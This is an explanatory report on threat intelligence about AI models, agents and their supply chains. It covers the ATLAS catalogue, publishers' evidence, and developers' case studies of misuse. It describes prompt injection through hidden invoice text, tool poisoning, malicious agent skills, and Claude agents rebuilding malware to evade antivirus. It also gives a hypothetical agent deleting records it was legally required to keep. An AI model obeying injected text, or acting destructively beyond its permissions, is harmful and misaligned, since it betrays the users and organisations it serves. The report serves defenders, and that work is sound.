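# Threat intelligence reports on AI models, agents and their supply chains, and how security leaders use them

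## What is threat intelligence about AI systems?

Threat intelligence is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their targets, produced to support a decision. Organisations have long used it to defend computer networks, and since 2024 a branch has developed that covers artificial intelligence. AI developers, cloud and security companies, public agencies and community groups publish reports on how criminals and state-backed groups misuse AI models and attack the systems that organisations build from those models. The main readers are security teams and the executives who lead them.

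### Data, notices, tests and intelligence

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines threat information as anything that helps an organisation protect itself against an attacker or detect one. This information becomes threat intelligence once someone has interpreted or enriched it enough to give context for a decision. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), a guide for the bank's programme of simulated attacks on financial firms, adds that intelligence must give the reader enough understanding to mitigate a harmful event.

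A line in a server log that records a connection to an unfamiliar internet address is raw data. If attackers use that address to collect stolen passwords, the address is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that defenders can search for. An analyst turns it into intelligence by finding out who controls the address, which software they broke into, and whether the reader's organisation uses that software.

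A vulnerability notice describes a weakness in a product and, usually, the fix. The Bank of England uses "threat" only for whoever takes advantage of a weakness, such as a software bug or a weak password, and not for the weakness itself. A notice can be urgent even if nobody is exploiting the flaw. When a criminal logs in with a stolen password, there may be nothing to patch, but threat intelligence can still matter.

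Threat intelligence about AI systems concerns what attackers do with models. It differs from a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as finding flaws in a program, and counting how many it completes. The evidence for threat intelligence is often indirect. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a criminal group's script that used a previously unknown flaw to get past two-factor authentication on a web administration tool. Google's analysts, whose company also sells threat intelligence, had high confidence that the group had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw. They based this on the script's textbook formatting, abundant explanatory comments and invented severity score. An inference like this is open to doubt in ways that a test score is not, but it provides evidence about an attack that a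 real group was planning.

### Three levels and a cycle

Analysts commonly sort intelligence into three levels, a scheme that the Bank of England takes from the research firm Gartner. Strategic intelligence helps executives and boards direct spending, and *Cyber threat intelligence*, from the engineering association IEEE, gives it a timescale of months. In Google's May report, for example, analysts described attackers in early 2026 targeting the software libraries and connectors around the leading AI models. They saw no attacker with a breakthrough method of bypassing the models' core security. A board could use that finding to shift money towards controlling those libraries and connectors.

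Operational intelligence describes particular groups and campaigns and guides a security team's work over weeks. Google's analysts reported that a suspected China-linked group had run two automated attack tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. A similar firm could check its own network for traces of those tools.

Tactical intelligence consists of technical details for detecting an attack. The Android malware PROMPTSPY, for example, sends a description of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model at a known web address and receives instructions for taps and swipes. Defenders can search their logs for the address, but legitimate apps use it too, so a match is weak evidence until someone finds out which app made the connection. PROMPTSPY's operators can also change their control servers and Gemini keys while the malware is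 running. Tactical intelligence often goes out of date this way, and the Bank of England warns that its value can fall to zero in days or even hours.

The work at all three levels follows a cycle, which the Bank of England divides into direction, collection, analysis, dissemination and review. It starts with a question from the person who has to make a decision, such as a security chief who wants to know whether staff may install skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and permissions so that it can act as well as answer. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, stresses that OpenClaw can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. An agent skill is an installable package of instructions, often with code, that extends what an agent can do.

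In the direction phase, an analyst turns the question into two tasks: finding out what malicious skills others have seen, and which employees run OpenClaw. In the collection phase, usually the most expensive, the analyst gathers the company's software records and outside reports, including Google's account of packages that posed as OpenClaw skills and contained hidden routines for running unauthorised commands. In the analysis phase, the analyst combines the two and might find that forty laptops run the agent and a dozen of them can reach customer data. The analyst sends the security chief a short memo in time for the decision, in language the chief can use, and the chief decides that staff may install only skills the security team has checked.

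Later, the analyst reviews whether the rule worked and whether the facts have changed. They may well have, since OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every skill published there. In practice the phases overlap, because analysis often shows that data is missing and the analyst has to go back and collect it. Johnson and colleagues would add a check before the decision, in which the organisation confirms that the information is correct and the threat relevant, and weighs the risk of acting on it against the risk of doing nothing.

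### The parts of an AI system

Companies seldom use an AI model by itself. The model takes in text and produces text, and an agent is software that acts on that output using tools, which are functions such as "read this mailbox" or "search the accounts". Agents get many of their tools from MCP servers, which offer tools or data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Skills give agents instructions for particular jobs. An AI gateway routes the organisation's requests to several model providers and often holds the access keys for all of them. Nearly every connection in the system depends on a credential, such as an access key, a password or a login token.

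A finance employee might ask an AI assistant to do something harmless, such as checking the cleaning contractor's latest invoice against the purchase order and drafting a reply.

1. The agent assembles a block of text from the employee's request, a skill for handling invoices and a description of each available tool.
2. It sends the text to the gateway, which attaches the provider's access key and forwards everything to the model.
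3. The model, which cannot open a mailbox itself, returns a line of text naming the mailbox tool and the message to fetch.
4. The agent passes this call to the MCP server for email, which uses its credential to retrieve the invoice.
5. The agent adds the invoice to the block of text and sends it all through the gateway again. The purchase order arrives in the same way.
6. The model writes the reply, and the agent saves it as a draft for the employee to read and send.

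By the fifth step, the model is working from a single continuous text written by at least four people: the employee, the skill's writer, the tools' developer and the cleaning contractor. It has no reliable way to determine which of them is authorized to give it instructions.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text where a model will read it to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Someone posing as the contractor could add a line to the invoice telling the model to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address. The employee might never notice it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists ways to hide such instructions, including making the text tiny, matching its colour to the background, and putting it in an image's pixels or a file's metadata.

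Tool poisoning hides malicious instructions in the description or output of a tool that the agent uses. For example, an agent processing a harmless invoice can still be attacked if the description of its mailbox tool, which the model reads at the first step, contains an instruction to copy every message elsewhere. MITRE also counts hidden code inside a tool as poisoning, and records that attackers have used a poisoned MCP server to steal private user data. Through one poisoned tool, an attacker may gain the use of the agent's other tools and permissions.

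Some attacks do not require deceiving the model. A malicious skill can run code on the employee's computer. A tampered gateway package can expose the keys that pass through it, as the compromise of the LiteLLM gateway in March 2026 showed. A model file from a public website can carry ordinary malware, and a thief with a valid credential can log in. Checking a component carefully at installation is not enough, because a later update can be malicious. In an attack MITRE calls *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, the attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then pushes a malicious update after most users have stopped looking closely.

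### Tool, target, and the agent that nobody attacked

Google's analysts divide their May report into "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target", and most of the literature follows the same distinction. AI is the tool when an attacker uses a model against a victim, who may not use AI at all. For example, one group tracked by Google told Gemini to act as a security expert while it looked for flaws in TP-Link device software. AI is the target when the attacker goes after an organisation's own models, agents or components.

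The two categories call for different responses. A company worried about attackers with better tools will patch faster and train staff to expect more convincing phishing, while one worried about its own assistant needs to know which components it runs and what each can access. A single incident can fall into both categories, though. Google's analysts point out that an intruder who reaches a company's internal AI systems could then use them to find and remove sensitive documents at scale.

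Harm can also occur without an attacker. Suppose the finance employee asks the agent to clear out old invoices, and it deletes records that the company must keep by law. Whether this counts as a threat depends on the definition. Johnson and colleagues define a threat as any event that could harm an organisation through, among other things, the unauthorised destruction of information, so no attacker is required. The Bank of England's definition is based on harmful actors and their intent, and its guide explicitly excludes accidents.

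Most threat reporting follows the narrower view. Google's May report has a category called "Rogue Actions", but it refers to attackers exploiting an AI system's permissions. A security team that relies only on threat reports will learn little about how its own agents fail without an attacker. Some precautions against attackers also limit these failures. For example, an agent that can only read invoices cannot delete them, whether it misreads a request or an attacker hijacks it.

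### Reading an ATLAS entry

Publishers describe similar attacks in different words, so many map their findings to two public catalogues that MITRE maintains. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer networks in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Both sort an attacker's behaviour by tactic (the immediate aim) and technique (the way of achieving it). A procedure is how a particular attacker carried out a technique in a particular case.

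One row in the appendix to Google's May report lists a tactic, a technique and a procedure. The tactic is Initial Access, meaning that the attacker is trying to get in. The technique is AML.T0010.001, AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software. The procedure is that the criminal group TeamPCP got in through compromised packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and through malicious changes proposed to GitHub projects, including those associated with LiteLLM.

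In the identifier AML.T0010.001, AML marks an entry in MITRE's ATLAS, T0010 is the technique of compromising the AI supply chain, and .001 narrows it to software. Other endings stand for hardware, data, models, container registries and agent tools. MITRE's entry covers software ranging from the frameworks developers use to build models to the configuration files of AI programs. An attacker may tamper with a legitimate package or publish a malicious one under a deceptive name. An attacker may also register a package name that language models tend to invent, so that anyone who follows a model's mistaken advice installs the attacker's code.

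Each technique also has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" is the next step up. "Realized", according to insidejob's *AI Software*, an unofficial copy of the entry, means that observers have seen it in real attacks. Applied to the invoice assistant, the ratings look like this:

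| Where the attacker enters | ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| A software package in the agent or gateway | AML.T0010.001, AI Software | Realized |
| A model from a public source | AML.T0010.003, Model | Realized |
| A tool or MCP server | AML.T0010.005, AI Agent Tool | Realized |
| A stolen password or key | AML.T0012, Valid Accounts | Realized |
| Hidden instructions in a document or image | AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Demonstrated |
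| False or malicious files in a database that the assistant searches | AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning | Demonstrated |
| The processors on which the model runs | AML.T0010.000, Hardware | Feasible |

The ratings rank evidence and don't measure how often an attack happens or how much damage it does. A technique may also remain at "Feasible" because victims cannot detect it.

Reports are hard to compare by their identifiers because the ATLAS and ATT&CK catalogues overlap, and ATLAS also includes activity in which AI is not the target. For example, Google's analysts list the automated registration of AI accounts under both AML.T0016.002 in ATLAS and T1588.007 in ATT&CK, although the attackers are only acquiring a tool.

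The catalogues also change. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project with banks, security vendors and other companies, and a move to monthly releases. On 28 April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two (*Updates*, April 2026), but Google's appendix, published thirteen days later, still uses the old heading. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) add more AI-related techniques. An apparent rise in a type of attack between two reports may therefore come from a new edition of the catalogue.

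### How developers' reports became a genre

MITRE's catalogue was created in October 2020, according to its records, before the developers' reports began. In the February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI dates its first threat reports to two years earlier, which puts the start in early 2024. The reports are largely case studies of people the company caught misusing its models.

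Other developers now do the same regularly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a standing team that investigates misuse of the company's Claude models. The team detects suspicious activity and works out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. It then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve safeguards, and shares them with governments, partners and the public when it sees reason to. Published cases are therefore by-products of enforcement and don't include misuse the team never detects.

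Successive reports have begun to build on one another. Google's May 2026 edition continues from its February edition and adds new malware families to those already described. Anthropic has moved from reporting single cases to analyzing 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, with the analysis mapped to version 18 of ATT&CK. OpenAI's February edition describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. In such an operation, each developer may have only part of the evidence.

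## Who publishes these reports, how often, and from what evidence?

In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on attackers who stole information from guests over hotel Wi-Fi and sent malware to their devices. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described the same method from the attackers' side. A suspected Russian espionage group had used Claude to build its tools and run its phishing, and Anthropic's investigators could see how the group organised the work. The two companies could report different parts of the campaign because they held different records.

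The most useful way to sort the publishers is by the records they can access. AI developers hold the accounts and conversations on their own services. Security and cloud companies collect data from customers' systems and investigate break-ins. Supply-chain researchers scan public collections of packages, models and agent skills. Survey publishers question security staff. Public agencies and community bodies mostly pool what others have found. Several publishers belong to more than one group.

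### AI developers

An AI developer's investigation usually starts with a user account. Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then read the user's prompts and the model's outputs, and look outside the service for signs of what happened next.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users writing in Simplified Chinese who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and asked for short comments and cartoons criticising US technology policy. Their requests contained terms typical of people connected with China's public security system. OpenAI found the results on X, posted by accounts that looked fake. It also found other X accounts that were amplifying the same material and falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked their data. These other accounts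 did not appear to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI linked them to the operation by their behaviour and similar histories. It found little sign that real people had engaged with the posts, and it could not establish which institution the users worked for.

Sometimes the best evidence in a report is the attackers' own description of their work. OpenAI's October 2026 edition drew on progress reports that Russian operators had written with ChatGPT for their superiors. The operators claimed to have tricked Peruvian schools into holding events about Ukraine, and a Peruvian outlet had covered one, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims, and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that the operators had asked ChatGPT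 to find incidents they could take credit for.

A developer can also turn its cases into a dataset, as Anthropic did with 832 banned accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) included only accounts they had enough detail on. They summarized each account's activity and extracted 13,873 observations of attack techniques from the summaries. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the threat the user posed, the model's capacity to help and the actual or potential harm. Claude graded the users' technical skill, which is part of the threat score.

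Developers' reports are good evidence of how attackers use models but weaker evidence of what the attacks achieve. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen propagandists use Gemini to draft articles and produce other material, but had not found that material in circulation. Developers can see more when an attacker runs an agent, because the agent's commands and the responses from the victim's systems can pass through the model. Anthropic could therefore time one intrusion at roughly three hours, from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment. It still had to treat some outcomes as the attackers' claims, including one group's assertion that it could control electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes.

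Developers cannot monitor the use of models that attackers download and run on private hardware. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models that can be run this way, so OpenAI's cases may miss much of that activity.

A developer may also have limited access to conversations on its own service. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* describes a monitoring system for business customers that Anthropic opened in public beta on 23 November 2026. Software looks for misuse across many requests, the customer's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back, and Anthropic receives only data about the alerts. Attackers steal business keys, and in one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to target other organisations. If this happened to a customer on the new system, the customer's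 staff would have to recognise the misuse and describe it to Anthropic before it could appear in a threat report.

### Security and cloud companies

Security companies generally gather evidence from the victim's side. Their products collect telemetry (automatic records of activity on users' systems), and their analysts investigate when something looks wrong. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on telemetry and casework from a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations, and on its researchers' study of malware samples and criminal forums.

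In May 2026, Sophos analysts discovered a rogue device in a customer's network that was continuously generating malware. They worked out from its files that about a dozen AI agents, each with its own role, had been writing attack tools and testing them against security products. The agents reported near-universal success in their notes, but the analysts judged that the evidence did not fully support this. Another Sophos team later confirmed that the same operator had gone on to deploy ransomware and steal data.

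Sophos calls this case unusual because the attacker left the development framework where analysts could examine it. Investigators normally find only the finished malware, which seldom shows whether a person or a model wrote it. Sophos therefore expects the true share of attacks involving AI to be higher than any vendor can prove.

In its yearly *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) counts more than 165 trillion security signals a day. A signal can be as minor as a login, and even a total this large does not show how many attacks involved an AI model.

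A vendor also knows most about the organisations that buy its products. Acronis found another remote-access tool on 63.1% of more than 1.8 million devices that already ran its own remote-management software, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. The figure therefore does not describe companies in general.

Google is both an AI developer and a security company, and its reports combine the two kinds of evidence. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the September edition, in which the evidence came from three places:

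- Staff at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a break-in and found that the attacker had run a group of AI agents from the victim's own cloud account.
- Google's analysts found an attacker's server exposed on the internet, with the agents' instruction files still on it.
- On Gemini, they watched a China-linked espionage group try to design an automated attack framework, and disabled the group's assets.

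Counting both cases as "AI attacks" hides the difference between the intention shown in the Gemini case and the completed theft shown in the Mandiant case.

### Researchers who scan public registries

A registry is a public website from which developers download components. PyPI is one, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, is another. Researchers can examine these components before any victim reports a problem. A typical scan runs as follows:

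1. Software downloads new and updated components from the registry.
2. It searches them for warning signs, such as a command that fetches a program from an unfamiliar address.
3. The researchers run suspicious components on an isolated machine and record what they do.
4. An analyst checks the results, since legitimate installers also download programs and change settings.
5. The researchers notify the registry's operator, who can remove the component, and publish its name and file hash so that others can search for it.

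Scanners for AI components have to examine ordinary language as well as code, because an agent skill may contain no harmful code, only a sentence telling the agent to send files somewhere. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Cisco (2026), which sells network and security products, has released free scanners for skills, MCP servers and a protocol that connects agents to each other. It has also released a tool that generates hostile pickle files for testing.

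According to Help Net Security, Acronis's researchers used this kind of evidence to count more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, and also found malware disguised as models and datasets on Hugging Face. JFrog, which sells software for storing and scanning packages, publishes a yearly report on the software supply chain. In the 2026 edition, JFrog warns that AI-driven development is increasing supply-chain threats faster than many organisations can secure themselves, according to *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (Underhill, 2026). VirusTotal, a Google service, uses dozens of antivirus engines to check files that users submit.

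A count of malicious components shows how many were published but not how many machines they reached, so the 575 skills could have reached thousands of laptops or hardly any. Public scans also miss companies' private registries, and a clean result applies only to the version scanned. A security team can find some of this missing information by comparing the published names with its own software inventory.

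### Surveys of security staff

Survey publishers write a questionnaire, recruit respondents and report what percentage chose each answer. Darktrace, which sells AI-based attack detection, surveyed security professionals for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) and promotes its platform on the same page as the results. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, combines answers from more than 500 security professionals with case studies and its own technical research in *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026).

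Darktrace found that 87% of the security leaders it surveyed think AI is significantly increasing the number of threats that need their attention. This figure measures opinion. Respondents cannot report attacks they never noticed, and Sophos found that even investigators who have the malware often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

Surveys are better at capturing plans and preparation, which telemetry doesn't record. In Cisco's survey, 83% of organisations planned to put AI agents into their business functions and 29% felt ready to do so securely. A security chief may find that comparison useful when asking for a larger budget, but it would be a poor reason to block a particular tool.

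### Public agencies and community channels

Public agencies and community bodies collect reports from many organisations, remove duplicates and identifying details, sort the cases into categories and publish the results. They seldom have a product to sell, but they depend on what victims notice and what others choose to tell them.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes a yearly *Threat Landscape* that sorts reported incidents by sector and type of attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes forecasts less regularly, including one in May 2025 on how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027. Volunteers at OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, compile ranked lists of the main risks in AI agents and in applications built on language models. Developers can use these as checklists, though the rankings reflect expert judgement as well as incidents.

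CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also issues orders. Sophos reports that on 10 June 2026 CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch the highest-risk flaws and cited AI as one reason attackers were moving faster. Anyone can read CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Two days after the order, CISA added a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices. Attackers had exploited that flaw within 24 hours of working attack code being published.

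An organisation that has suffered an AI incident can report it through several channels:

- **CISA** published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses with the agency and its partners.
- **MITRE** set up an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Participants submit incidents and receive anonymised data on the incidents of others.
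- **The AI Incident Database** is a public collection to which anyone can submit a case. Its editors group news stories and other reports by incident and include accidents, which most threat reports leave out.

A company that wants help during an attack should go to the national agency, and one that wants to warn its peers anonymously could use MITRE's scheme. Cases usually enter the AI Incident Database only after somebody has written about them publicly, so incidents that companies keep quiet seldom appear there.

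Pooling can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Anthropic's account of a Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025 reappears in Sophos' report and in the study by Guru and colleagues, so all three publications rely on one investigation of the campaign. Guru and colleagues also shared some of their results with Verizon for its yearly report on data breaches. Mistakes can spread the same way. According to Sophos, the Verizon report covers PromptLock, a supposed case of ransomware using AI that later turned out to be most likely an academic experiment.

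### How often the reports appear

OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts by October 2025. Since June 2025 it has published a threat report about every four months, most recently on 8 October 2026. It also releases single cases between reports. In August 2026 these included a scam network in Cambodia (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*) and a Russian influence operation (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*).

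The Google Threat Intelligence Group now publishes its analysis more often. It released the first edition in January 2025 and updated it that November, then published four more editions at intervals of between 10 and 17 weeks, the latest on 16 November 2026. On the same day, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the company's AI Threat Defense product alongside the findings. The group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, called for "agentic defence" in comments quoted in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He may well be right, but Google sells this kind of defence and so has a commercial interest in his recommendation.

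Anthropic publishes less regularly. It released threat reports in March, August and November 2025, but its next full edition did not appear until 10 September 2026, the date given in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| Publisher and publication | Latest edition | Actual interval | Evidence | What the publisher sells | Main blind spot |
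|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threat reports | September 2026 | 3 to 10 months | Misuse of Claude accounts | AI models | Attacks that use other models |
| OpenAI, threat reports | October 2026 | About 4 months, with single cases between | ChatGPT accounts, matched to public posts | AI models | What happens outside ChatGPT and public websites |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, AI Threat Tracker | November 2026 | 10 to 17 weeks since November 2025 | Gemini accounts, break-ins, own research | AI models, cloud and security services | Use of other models that leaves no trace in code |
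| Microsoft, Digital Defense Report | 2026 | Yearly | Signals from its products and services | Software, cloud and security services | Whether a model played a part |
| Sophos, AI Security | 2026 | No stated schedule | Casework, telemetry, criminal forums | Managed security | Preparation on attackers' own machines |
| Acronis, Cyber Pulse | 2026 | No stated schedule | Customers' devices, investigations, public registries | Backup and remote management | Organisations that are not customers |
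| Cisco, State of AI Security | 2026 | Yearly | Survey, policy review, own research | Network and security products | How often laboratory attacks occur in practice |
| JFrog, supply-chain report | 2026 | Yearly | Software packages and models | Package storage and scanning | Harm after installation |
| HiddenLayer, AI Threat Landscape | 2026 | Yearly | Survey of over 500 people, own research | Protection for AI systems | Attacks that respondents missed |
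| Darktrace, State of AI Cybersecurity | 2026 | Yearly | Survey | AI-based attack detection | Attacks that respondents missed |
| MITRE, ATLAS | 2026 | Monthly | Research and contributed incidents | Nothing; non-profit | How common a technique is |
| AI Incident Database | Continuous | Continuous | Public reports of incidents | Nothing; non-profit | Incidents that nobody made public |

A newly published report can describe events that are months old. Anthropic's September report covers cases from as far back as December 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign detected in mid-September 2025, about two months before publication. Investigators need time to work out what happened, and early publication can warn an attacker who is still active. These reports are therefore more useful for deciding what to change over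 the next few months than for learning about an attack in progress.

### Choosing a small set

Four of the twelve sources are enough for a security chief at most organisations, if each has access to something the others lack.

At the company from the previous section, forty laptops run OpenClaw and a dozen of them can reach customer data. Its security chief might start with Google's tracker, which appears often and combines evidence from accounts, break-ins and research. OpenAI's reports would add more accounts but much the same kind of evidence. Sophos' casework would add more, because it shows what attackers did inside networks that Google may never have examined. For OpenClaw skills, the chief needs a source that scans registries and publishes the names of malicious packages. The fourth choice could be CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which someone on the team should check every working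 day.

The chief can test the selection against recent incidents by asking which source would have warned the company, and when. A malicious skill would probably show up first in the registry scans. Attackers exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to Sophos. A quarterly report would have come too late, so the team needs the gateway developer's security notices as well as CISA's catalogue. All four sources would probably miss an agent accidentally deleting customer records, so the chief might add the AI Incident Database.

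The team can also use the test to decide which sources to drop. If two newsletters keep summarising the same Anthropic investigation, the team can read Anthropic's original and cancel both. A yearly survey may be worth an hour's reading at budget time, when the board asks how the company compares with others.

None of these publishers can reliably observe someone who prepares an attack with a downloaded model on a private machine. The first evidence of that attack may be in the company's own logs, where its staff will have to find it.

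## What do AI developers report about the misuse of their models?

An attacker who uses a commercial AI model leaves a record of every request with the developer, but most of the requests look innocent. In the hacking cases that OpenAI published in October 2025, users asked ChatGPT to fix code, translate emails and explain how to encrypt a connection, as legitimate programmers do every day. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in how an account behaves and give little weight to any single request.

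### From a suspicious account to a ban

In one of the October cases, people used a group of ChatGPT accounts to draft polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese that appeared to come from academics and conference organisers. They also used the accounts to write software for controlling computers remotely. Either activity could have been legitimate, but together they looked like preparation for phishing.

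To identify the users, OpenAI's investigators compared the accounts with reports from the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. Some of the code written with ChatGPT overlapped with malware in those reports. At least one user had registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party, and OpenAI judged that the work was consistent with Chinese intelligence priorities. A set of Korean-language accounts had active hours and interests typical of North Korean hackers, but the investigators could not confirm the link.

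OpenAI banned both groups of accounts, and in the Korean-language case it also gave its partners indicators of compromise. Developers then use what they learn to improve their safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that, after studying a year of banned accounts, Anthropic updated the software that screens Claude's conversations for misuse. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some requests outright, such as those for ransomware. Security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack can go through a verification programme.

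These measures may not stop the attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI accepts that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely hampering people who use the models for defence.

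### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts gives a better indication of which kinds of misuse are common than single cases do. Guru and colleagues mapped the accounts to ATT&CK techniques, counting help with writing malware as T1587.001 and help with disguising it as T1027. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

Some 560 accounts, or 67.3%, used Claude to develop malware, which was the most common purpose. The figure rises to 574 with other attack tools included. About 65% of the accounts sought help hiding malicious code, and 55% sought help weakening a victim's defences. Far fewer used Claude for live work inside a network. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others.

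Because the sample covers only well-documented accounts, the percentages may not hold for all misuse of Claude. The study also counts each account as one actor, although one person can run several. OpenAI caught a Russian-speaking malware developer using multiple ChatGPT accounts.

Each account's risk score is the sum of its ratings for threat, the model's contribution and harm, so an account used to build working malware with Claude scores well above zero even if it has no known victim. A high score means that a case is worrying, not that an attack is likely to succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

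They also found that technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When they removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill would then account for only about 8% of the variation in that score. The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration now separates the most dangerous users from the rest. Orchestration here means building software around a model so that it can carry out an attack stage by stage, using the results so far to choose its next step. Their main example is GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts had used a similar range of techniques.

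This is plausible, but the study does not test it across the 832 accounts. ATT&CK has no codes for orchestration, so the analysts could not count it as they counted malware. The closest behavior they measured was lateral movement. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole sample. That difference is partly a result of the scoring method, which includes the model's contribution, so users who hand it more of the attack tend to score higher. The evidence that skill predicts risk poorly is much stronger than the evidence that orchestration predicts it well.

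### GTG-20006

The suspected Russian group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks provides an example of orchestration. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments say is part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. One operator was a Russian speaker who went by "JackPoterz".

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The group was particularly interested in military drones.

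The operators did much of the work through agent skills they had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude researched and registered web addresses for phishing, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. It ran commands and collected passwords inside some networks under the operators' direction. It sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen login tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without anyone present.

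The group also used Claude to keep its malware hidden. Agents checked whether security products had started to detect the malware, and if so, other agents altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Antivirus companies have long relied on attackers needing time and money to replace a tool once it becomes known. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now replace tools faster than defenders can detect them, "at least in theory". It does not say how long a rebuild took, so the case does not show how large an advantage the method gives.

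People still made the main decisions. The operators chose each target, reviewed what they had stolen and rewrote the skills when the automated work needed refining.

The group copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, a method it used to target at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

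Microsoft's July 2026 report, *CaptiveCrunch*, describes the hotel attacks from the victims' side. Microsoft calls the attackers Storm-2945 and considers them part of Midnight Blizzard. Its analysts found malware that could record keystrokes and switch on a victim's microphone or camera. They also found that AI supported "a significant portion" of the group's operations. In one program, detailed and consistent comments suggested that a model had helped write the code.

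Microsoft's and Anthropic's findings fit together well. Microsoft's analysts did not know how the attackers had entered the hotel networks, but they had noticed similar equipment at many of the sites and suspected that a shared service was involved. Anthropic later reported that the group had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Anthropic also lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and one of the programs that Microsoft analysed posed as a "Cloud Sync Service".

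Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the investigations were not fully independent, but Microsoft also had its own evidence from affected networks and devices. Another security company, ReliaQuest, had described part of the campaign on 23 July, before either investigation was published. Few cases of AI misuse have this much supporting evidence from outside the developer.

### Scams and influence campaigns

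OpenAI's reports cover fraud and propaganda at least as much as hacking. Its investigators repeatedly see three stages in scams, which they call the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money).

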